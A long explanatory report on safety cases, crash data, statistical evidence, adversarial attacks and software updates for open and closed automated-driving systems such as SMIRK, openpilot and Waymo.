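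Borg and colleagues believe that SMIRK was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors. This makes it a better test of the method than another example from York would have been, because newcomers must rely on the written instructions and cannot fill gaps from memory. Borg and colleagues found that they had to make many design decisions that no earlier publication had discussed, and they urged other teams to report theirs.

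Reuse can also make a number seem better supported than it is. A third project could cite both AMLAS and SMIRK as precedents for requiring a detector to identify 93% of pedestrians, even though SMIRK took the figure from the AMLAS example. Developers who copy a requirement should therefore record where its number came from and why it suits the new system.

Pedestrian detection has become a standard example in this field. Borg and colleagues list several other projects that used it to illustrate a pattern for safety cases, a catalogue of concerns about neural networks, or a template for reporting on them. Teams that later work on pedestrian detection can compare their requirements with those of other projects. Developers writing requirements for detecting a fallen load or a deer probably have much less earlier work to draw on.

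### Why data and perception are hard to specify

A programmer can implement the rule that SMIRK should look for a pedestrian when the time to collision drops below 4 seconds, and a tester can check it. A requirement that the training data should represent all pedestrians is much harder to make precise. The developers have to decide which differences between people matter, such as age, clothing, posture or having a pushchair, and how many examples of each they need. They could always add more differences, and any they don't think of will be missing from both the requirement and the data.

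Non-functional requirements specify how well a system should work rather than what it should do. De Martino and Palomba (2023), in *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 69 research papers on such requirements for machine learning. They found 30 requirements, including fairness, security and privacy, and more than 23 challenges in dealing with them. The requirements often conflict. For instance, SMIRK's anomaly detector helped the system meet its limit on false positives but also made it miss a construction worker.

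The papers in such a review describe what researchers consider difficult, which may differ from what engineers find difficult in practice. Habibullah and Horkoff interviewed ten machine-learning engineers about how they identify and measure non-functional requirements, which ones they consider important and what makes them difficult. De Martino and Palomba report that the literature supports the challenges identified in the interviews. Ten people are too few to show how common each challenge is, but this agreement makes it less likely that the challenges were specific to the engineers' employers.

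The usual measures of a network's quality do not measure safety. Borg and colleagues cite Willers and colleagues, who argue that a model's accuracy alone is not enough to determine its safety, and that it is still an open question how to decide when a safety case has covered a concern sufficiently. Two pedestrian detectors could both score 97% even if one missed people at random and the other missed everyone in a wheelchair.

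Some requirements are also implicit in technical choices, such as the formula used to select the best version of a network during training. Borg and colleagues found that this formula contains essential decisions about trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it. An engineer who keeps the default may unknowingly decide how to weigh missed pedestrians against false alarms, and no requirements document would record that decision.

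There are also organisational reasons. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reports that software projects often do without systematic requirements work because it is hard to budget for and few people specialise in it. The shortage is worse in machine-learning projects. Appel also cites Maalej and colleagues, who argue that requirements specialists must extend their methods to data. Few teams have a two-year project like SMIRK's to pay for such work.

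### Testing language models on public safety documents

Developers could save some of this effort by having a language model draft a hazard analysis or a safety argument, and researchers could use published examples to test such drafts. For example, a researcher could give a model the description of SMIRK and its operational design domain, ask for a list of hazards, and compare it with the developers' list. The researcher could also ask for a safety argument and check whether each claim is supported by suitable evidence.

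The score would need careful interpretation because SMIRK's safety case has been public since 2022, and a model may have seen it in training and may reproduce it from memory. A fairer test would use a changed system, for example SMIRK on a road with parked cars, and a new reference answer that experts write and keep private until the test is over.

The published list is also incomplete, so a hazard missing from it may still be valid. If a model listed the risk that SMIRK might fail to brake for a person lying in the road, matching against the published list would count this as an error, even though SMIRK's requirements do omit such people. Experts should therefore judge the additional items without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. They should count the serious hazards each draft missed separately from the trivial ones, because missing one serious hazard can matter more than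 getting twenty entries right.

Experience with simpler documents suggests caution about drafting safety cases automatically. According to Appel, fully automated tools for documenting models often introduce errors and biases. Appel prefers interactive tools that guide a developer through the questions, but accepts an automatic draft if the model would otherwise have no documentation. In a safety case, a plausible but mistaken draft could be worse than a blank page, because a busy reviewer may not realize that nobody has done the analysis.

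### What model documentation leaves out

Few open models come with anything like a safety case. Usually, the most they include is a model card, a short document that describes the model's purpose, training, performance and limitations. Researchers proposed model cards in 2019, and similar formats exist for datasets.

Appel cites a study by Liang and colleagues of how often developers use the model card format when the site hosting their models encourages it. Fewer than half of the models had a card. Developers filled in the sections on training and citation most often, while fewer than 20% of the cards had anything in the sections on risks, limitations and bias or on environmental impact. Fewer than one model in ten therefore had its risks documented. Most shared models are not meant for cars, so this figure does not apply directly to safety-critical systems, but a developer who builds such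 a system from a shared model would often have to find the model's weaknesses without help.

Lack of time is probably part of the explanation. In a 2020 survey of 146 software practitioners, which Appel also cites, Aghajani and colleagues found that documentation commonly contained errors and gaps, mainly because people had too little time to write it. Machine learning makes the task harder because many people who have to document a model are not experts in the subject.

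Even completed cards lack security information, because the standard formats do not cover it and practitioners rarely add it themselves. In interviews by Boenisch and colleagues, almost two thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attack types the interviewers mentioned. Appel proposes adding a security section to model cards and the equivalent documents for datasets.

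For a pedestrian detector, such a section could state who was able to alter the training data, whether anyone had tested the model against deliberately altered images, and how users can check that a downloaded file is genuine. SMIRK has far more documentation than any model card, but it would lack most of this information too, because its safety case does not cover deliberate attacks.

Releasing a model's weights changes which attacks matter. Appel reports that practitioners worry most about poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, and about theft of the model, whereas most research concerns evasion, in which an attacker alters the input to cause a wrong answer. Nobody needs to steal a model with open weights, but an attacker can study the network as closely as its developers can and may find an altered coat or road sign that deceives it. Defenders can use the same access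 to find the weakness first, if someone has time to look and someone else will repair what they find.

### What it costs to publish

SMIRK's team has described the obstacles to publishing a complete safety case. Partners in the project feared liability, and the team made individual contributions hard to trace. Nobody in the project was willing to host the 185 gigabytes of images. Funding for maintenance ended with the project.

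The fear of liability is understandable even though SMIRK runs only in a simulator, because RISE cannot prevent someone from copying the code into a real car. If that car injured somebody, a lawyer could quote the public safety case, in which named engineers conclude that the component is safe. A company that keeps its safety case private has less of this risk because fewer people can read it.

Hiding who did what protects the contributors but weakens SMIRK's safety case, because readers cannot verify that development and verification were separate, which is one of the main reasons to believe the test results. Readers know that different companies led the two activities, but they cannot check whether any individual worked on both or saw the verification images early.

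Some evidence is also a person's judgement, and its value depends on who made it. For example, a rating of how well drivers could control ghost braking deserves more weight from someone who has studied drivers' reactions than from someone who trains networks. Readers who cannot trace a decision also don't know whom to ask about it. One of SMIRK's limits is 1% in the requirements and 3% in the test results, and whoever changed it could probably explain why in a sentence. Apollo's developers discussed their bugs with Garcia and colleagues, which helped the researchers classify the bugs more accurately.

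A project could keep its members anonymous without losing all of this information. It could give each contributor a code, publish that person's role, relevant experience and access to the data, and attach the code to every decision and test. A university or an assessment body could hold the list of names. Readers could then check that no one had both trained and verified the model, though they would have to trust the list holder's assurance that each code stood for a different person.

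The images would cost little to store for a month, but somebody has to keep them available for years, answer questions and decide who may use them. The project had no host of its own, so AI Sweden took on that work for SMIRK. It gives access only to its partners, which has had a lasting effect on how open the system is. A small public sample, with a few hundred images of each figure and shape, would have let anyone try the detector and look for obvious problems, even if the full set stayed with a single host.

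Maintenance is the work that developers most easily overlook, because it continues after the software is finished. The bug study gives some idea of how much is needed. More than a quarter of the recorded bugs in Apollo and Autoware were configuration errors, and Autoware's build errors came largely from changes in other people's software, such as new versions of the robotics software it runs on. A foundation with corporate members supports Autoware, and Baidu supports Apollo. SMIRK also depends on other people's software but has no budget for keeping up with changes in it. Even a large company may decide the work is no longer worthwhile, as LG did with the SVL simulator.

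A project that lacks the resources for maintenance can at least preserve a working copy. Apollo and Autoware both supply a container image, which bundles a program with the other software it needs. An archived image of SMIRK would spare researchers from tracking down old packages. With the dataset from AI Sweden, they could rerun the pedestrian detector years later as the developers left it.

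## Whether findings on open systems hold for vehicles on the road

Most of what researchers know about SMIRK, Apollo and Autoware comes from simulators, code and documents. They need crash records to learn how well such systems protect people in traffic, but most of those records concern commercial cars whose software outsiders cannot read.

### Pedestrian braking in real crashes

Many new cars brake automatically for pedestrians. To estimate how many crashes this prevents, researchers compare cars that have the system with cars that don't. Crash counts alone could mislead them, because one group may drive more than the other. To correct for this, they can estimate how much each group drives by counting crashes that the system should not affect, such as being hit from behind. Suppose each group is hit from behind 1,000 times, and in the same period the cars without the system hit 50 pedestrians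 and the cars with it hit 40. The system then appears to prevent a fifth of pedestrian crashes.

Ghost braking can distort this calculation by making a faulty system look more effective than it is. If 50 of the 1,000 rear-end collisions happened because the system braked for nothing, only 950 reflect ordinary driving. The cars with the system would then have hit about 42 pedestrians per 1,000 ordinary rear-end collisions, so the true reduction would be 16%. These numbers are invented.

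Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, cite a dozen studies of real crashes and summarise them as showing a limited safety effect for pedestrians and cyclists, but don't quantify the effect. They also cite tests in which systems performed worse as conditions became more realistic, for example with other people nearby, different clothing or bad weather.

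Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, tests pedestrian braking on a track. Petersson and colleagues describe its scenarios as greatly simplified and warn that a system may not perform as well in traffic. They do not test this directly by comparing the ratings of particular cars with their crash records. In 2026 Euro NCAP began to make the scenarios more realistic, but it changes only one condition at a time from the 2023 versions. The next update is due in 2029.

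The team included people from two carmakers, two insurers and a test track that belongs to RISE, the institute behind SMIRK. They focused on crashes in which a car and a pedestrian, both moving in straight lines, cross paths. Depending on the dataset, this situation accounts for 52% to 69% of crashes between cars and pedestrians and 63% to 82% of the deaths. It also dominates SMIRK's images. However, many of the real crashes happened in conditions that SMIRK's developers excluded.

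| Share of straight-crossing crashes | Germany, injury crashes (1,017) | Sweden, insurance claims (275) | Sweden, fatal crashes (79) | In SMIRK's domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, dusk or dawn | 28% | 42% | 57% | No |
| Something blocked the view | 41% | At least 37% | Not given | No |
| At or near an intersection or roundabout | 37% | 37% | 54% | No |

The last two rows combine categories that Petersson and colleagues list separately. Only 1% to 8% of the crashes happened where the speed limit was 60 km/h or more, so few of them happened on fast rural roads like SMIRK's. A perfect result within SMIRK's domain would therefore leave most of these crashes untested.

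### Crashes in cars that already had the system

The researchers also examined 140 crashes in detail. At least 52 involved cars equipped with a system meant to protect pedestrians or cyclists. Something had blocked the view in 22 of these, but the researchers recorded no obstruction in the other 30, so obstructed views cannot explain all the collisions.

Researchers cannot tell from these 52 crashes how often the systems fail, because a crash database omits cases in which the car stopped in time for a pedestrian. Some of the crashes may be partial successes, in which the car braked and hit the pedestrian at a lower speed. SMIRK's developers counted two such collisions as passes, but an insurer would record both as crashes.

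The lack of data on successful braking also makes it hard to identify what causes crashes. Of 33 crashes recorded by Volvo cars, 32 happened near posts, fences or similar objects, which might confuse a sensor, but nearly every city crossing has a post beside it. To find out whether posts contribute, researchers would need to know how often posts were present when the car braked correctly. Petersson and colleagues accept that these cases were not a representative sample and offer them as a source of hypotheses.

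The 33 Volvo crashes came with camera images from just before the impact. An outside researcher would learn a great deal by running those images through the car's own detector, but Volvo holds the images and doesn't publish the detector. Anyone can run SMIRK's detector, but there is no real crash to run it on.

For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. In 471 reconstructed German crashes, however, drivers hardly braked. When the pedestrian came from the right, the car's average speed was 37 km/h two seconds before the collision and still 33 km/h at impact. The data leave out drivers who braked in time, so they don't refute the rating, but a developer should measure how often drivers react before relying on them.

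Real pedestrians also move differently from simulated ones. At a crossing in Stockholm, sensors recorded people slowing as they approached and speeding up just before they stepped into the road. At another, in Norway, many cut the corner instead of crossing at a right angle. The simulated pedestrians in SMIRK's tests move in a straight line at a constant speed, so the tests do not cover a person who hesitates at the kerb and then sets off.

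### openpilot, with open code and few crash data

openpilot is the clearest case of open driving software in everyday use. Its developer, comma.ai, sells a $999 device that a driver mounts on the windscreen and connects to the car's electronics. The device watches the road through cameras and steers, accelerates or brakes through the car's own controls. By 2026 the software worked with more than 325 car models.

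On 21 September 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of about 30,000 of these devices. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that in five crashes the cars had run into stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured another 11. NHTSA's early review suggested that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead. The investigation is preliminary, and NHTSA has not decided whether the product has a defect.

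The agency learned of the crashes from a consumer complaint, contacts with police and reports under its Standing General Order. The order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or Level 2 assistance, in which the system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported a proposal to extend the reporting for three more years. Lambert found four of the five crash reports in the public data. Open code played little part in this, because companies with closed software must file the same reports.

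Investigators still have to establish what was controlling each car. The Chinese news article *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that openpilot controls both steering and speed in some cars but only steering in others, where the manufacturer's cruise control does the braking. If a car of the second kind hits a stopped vehicle, the fault may lie in software that comma.ai did not write. A device can also be on without controlling anything. According to Lambert, NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", which does not specify the number of crashes or whether the system was engaged or only on in each.

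In one of the fatal crashes, in February 2026, a Toyota in Louisiana hit an empty police car that had stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, killing two passengers in the back of the Toyota. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) reported that the device was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that people outside comma.ai had modified. An open licence allows such changes, so a study of openpilot's official code, or a good record for that code, would not necessarily apply to this car.

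comma.ai's own documents describe the weakness at issue. According to Infobae, the company's website warns that stationary vehicles in the same lane can affect the cruise control and that the system has limits in hard braking. The driver must always be able to take over by pressing a pedal or the cancel button, and a camera checks whether the driver is paying attention. A car that fails to brake for a stopped vehicle may therefore still be doing everything its documents promise.

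openpilot's documentation also refers to ISO 26262, but failing to recognise a stopped car with all the parts working is a SOTIF problem. So is foreseeable misuse, and Lambert reported that NHTSA quoted the company's advertising, including the promise that openpilot can drive for hours "without intervention". Drivers who believe this may stop watching the road, although the company's fine print tells them not to.

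### Waymo, with closed code and published outcomes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, keeps its driving software closed but publishes figures on its crashes and mileage. Outsiders can use these figures to compare the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, which nobody can do from source code.

The comparison depends heavily on the figure for human drivers. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 30 injury crashes in 50 million miles, and police in the same city record 1.5 injury crashes per million miles of human driving. Human drivers would have had 75 crashes, so the fleet has 60% fewer. But people don't report every crash to the police, whereas a robotaxi company has to report its own. If a third of the human crashes go unreported, the expected number rises to about 112 and the fleet has 73% fewer.

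Other adjustments can reduce the robotaxis' advantage. Robotaxis are new and well maintained, while the crash rate for human drivers includes old cars and drunk drivers. A comparison with sober drivers in new cars would be less favourable to robotaxis, and it may be the fairer one for a passenger who would otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi. The mix of roads also matters, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. A reader should therefore check which roads, vehicles and kinds of crash each side of a comparison includes, and who chose them.

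An overall crash rate can also miss a particular fault, because it leaves out dangerous violations that cause no crash. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

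Outsiders discovered this fault by watching the cars, but without the code they could not find out why it happened. Anyone can look for the cause of a similar fault in openpilot's official version and test a correction, but they cannot learn from the code how often the fault occurs on the road. A city can use Waymo's published outcomes to judge whether the fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do, provided the comparison is fair, but cannot use them to predict what the cars will do in a situation they have not met.

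### What a run without failures establishes

Outcome data and tests are informative only in large amounts. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n trials succeed, statisticians set this expression equal to 0.05 and solve for p to get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than the bound, at least one failure would occur more than 95% of the time. For large n, the bound is about 3/n (the 3/n rule), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

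SMIRK never braked in 26 simulated runs toward geometric shapes, 13 in planned scenarios and 13 in slightly altered repeats. The 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of braking for such objects is therefore 10.9%. Even if SMIRK braked for one such object in nine, it would have had about a 5% chance of passing every test. At that rate, a car that met one such object an hour would make an unnecessary emergency stop about every nine hours.

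Even this bound is too favourable, because the 26 drives were not independent. Each repeat was so similar to its original that both would usually end the same way. Counting only the 13 planned scenarios, the bound is 20.6%. The drives also used no more than four different shapes. If the shape alone decides whether SMIRK brakes, there were at most four independent trials, and the bound is 53%.

All these bounds hold only if the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will meet. SMIRK's developers instead chose scenarios to cover pairs of values, which is a sensible way to look for faults but ignores how common each situation is. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% in the dark. It would miss 10.5% in a test with equal numbers of each. On the road, the same detector would miss 6.3% if 28% of encounters happened in poor light, the share in the German crashes,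 and 11.8% if 57% did, the share in the fatal Swedish crashes.

If engineers know how common each situation is, they can correct for this by testing each one separately and weighting the results. The correction can be large. Straight crossings make up 69% of pedestrian crashes in the raw German data, but 52% after Petersson and colleagues weight the cases to represent all police-reported crashes. Weighting can't help with a situation that nobody tested. SMIRK's 26 drives never included an animal or a traffic cone standing in its lane, so they provide no bound on how often it would brake for either.

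### How many miles a claim about deaths requires

The same calculation gives a very long distance for fatal crashes, which occur roughly once every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that a system's rate is lower, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, and each one that occurred would increase the distance required.

| Fatal crashes observed | Miles needed to show a rate below 1 per 100 million |
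|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

The table assumes that crashes happen independently and at a constant rate. It counts fatal crashes rather than deaths because one crash can kill several people, as in Louisiana, and those deaths are not independent.

openpilot's users had reportedly driven more than 402 million miles by 2026, and NHTSA's investigation includes two fatal crashes. That is 0.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about half the national average. But the 95% upper bound is 1.6, well above the average, and the table shows that 402 million miles with two fatal crashes is not enough. On these figures, openpilot could be safer or more dangerous than ordinary driving.

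More miles would narrow the range but would not make the comparison fair. Drivers probably use openpilot mostly on motorways, which are safer per mile than other roads. The total may include miles with the system switched off, and there may be fatal crashes that NHTSA does not know about. These factors would make openpilot look safer than it is, but it may not have been in control in both of the fatal crashes NHTSA does know about. Drivers also prevent some crashes by taking over, so the record reflects the safety of openpilot together with its drivers, not the software alone.

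Researchers can get answers sooner by counting more common events, such as injuries or emergency braking. If injury crashes are 50 times as frequent as fatal ones, a fleet needs to drive 6 million miles without an injury crash, rather than 300 million without a fatal one, to show a rate below the average. But a system may reduce common events without reducing rare ones. For example, a car that avoids most minor collisions at junctions may still fail to detect a stopped police car at motorway speed.

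### Attacks on open and closed models

Crash records mostly describe accidents, so they reveal little about deliberate attempts to deceive a car. Openness affects these attempts more directly, because an attacker who has a network's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the output, make the most damaging changes, and repeat until the network gives a wrong answer. A defender can use the same calculation to train the network to resist such changes.

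Documentation helps both sides too, as SMIRK's design shows. Suppose someone prints a pattern on a coat to hide the wearer from SMIRK. At 70 km/h, SMIRK starts looking for the person about 78 metres away, and the car needs roughly 24 metres to stop, assuming it slows by 8 metres per second every second. SMIRK therefore has about 28 images in which to detect the person in time. A pattern that works on 95% of images would work on all 28 only 24% of the time, assuming its successes are independent.

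An attacker who had read SMIRK's documentation would target the anomaly detector instead, because its rejections are permanent. The pattern would need to work only once, on the first image in which the pedestrian detector finds the person. A pattern with the same 95% success rate would therefore stop SMIRK from braking 95% of the time. Defenders can read the same documentation and change the rule, for example by letting SMIRK reconsider rejected objects. Nobody has tested such a coat on SMIRK, and the driver could still brake.

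An attacker can develop a misleading pattern on an open system and then try it on a closed one, but this will probably fail often. Borg and colleagues describe DeepXplore, a tool that alters an image until similar driving networks give different answers, so the altered image misleads one network but not another. A commercial car may also combine several sensors, compare successive images or check a road sign against a map, so an error in its network does not always make the car respond wrongly.

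A sticker that fools a research model may do nothing to a commercial car. Such poor transfer is good news for the car's owner, but it is weaker evidence that the car is secure, because the attack was designed for a different system. An attacker who buys the car can try hundreds of patterns on it and keep those that work. The best published attack also matters more than the average, because an attacker can use the one pattern in 20 that works and ignore the 19 that fail.

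An attacker targeting openpilot does not need to rely on transfer from another model, because an owner can study the network that drives the car. Researchers have the same access, so when they report a weakness to comma.ai, they can show that it affects the real product.

### When the software changes

A finding about one release may not apply to the next. comma.ai released version 0.10.0 of openpilot in August 2025 and version 0.11.0 in March 2026. The newer version did not exist when the Louisiana crash happened, so studying its code could mislead someone trying to understand the crash, and the car was running FrogPilot in any case. According to Lambert, comma.ai wrote in its crash report only that the device "appears" to have been running third-party software. An outside researcher has little chance of confirming what a device was running if the company that sold it cannot.

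Software updates also weaken the mileage evidence. The 402 million miles cover years of releases, and most were driven on software that few people still use. To collect 300 million miles on a single release, all 30,000 devices would each have to cover 10,000 miles before the next release. Developers can still use some of the older evidence if they show that an update did not change the relevant behaviour, but retraining a network can change its output for any input. They would at least need to record the software version for every crash and every mile.

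A repair may not work either. Waymo finished installing new software in November 2025 and the next month recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for running school bus stop signs. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had solved the problem. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reported that, according to the agency, most of the incidents had occurred after the repair.

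This shows that the update did not eliminate the violations, but it may still have made them less frequent. Suppose the cars met 10,000 stopped buses before the update and committed 10 violations, then met 100,000 afterwards and committed 20. Two thirds of the violations would have followed the update, even though the rate had fallen by 80%. In a statement quoted by The Straits Times, Waymo said it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. That is only moderately reassuring, because a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody notices it, and most schools close for the summer. The number of stopped buses the cars met in each period would settle much of the disagreement.

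A new release can also leave an old fault in place, and investigators can sometimes check whether it has. In 2024, two Fords using the company's BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that even the most recent versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. Ford's software is closed, so this kind of check is possible without public code, but investigators need access to the facts about both the crash and the later releases.

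Researchers who study a published model must also show that a car is running it. A developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone with access to the car's computer can then hash the file stored there and compare the two codes. A match proves that the weights are the same, but the confidence threshold, the rules around the network and the processor's rounding errors may still differ, and any of these can change whether the car brakes. Closed systems such as Waymo's have no published file to compare.
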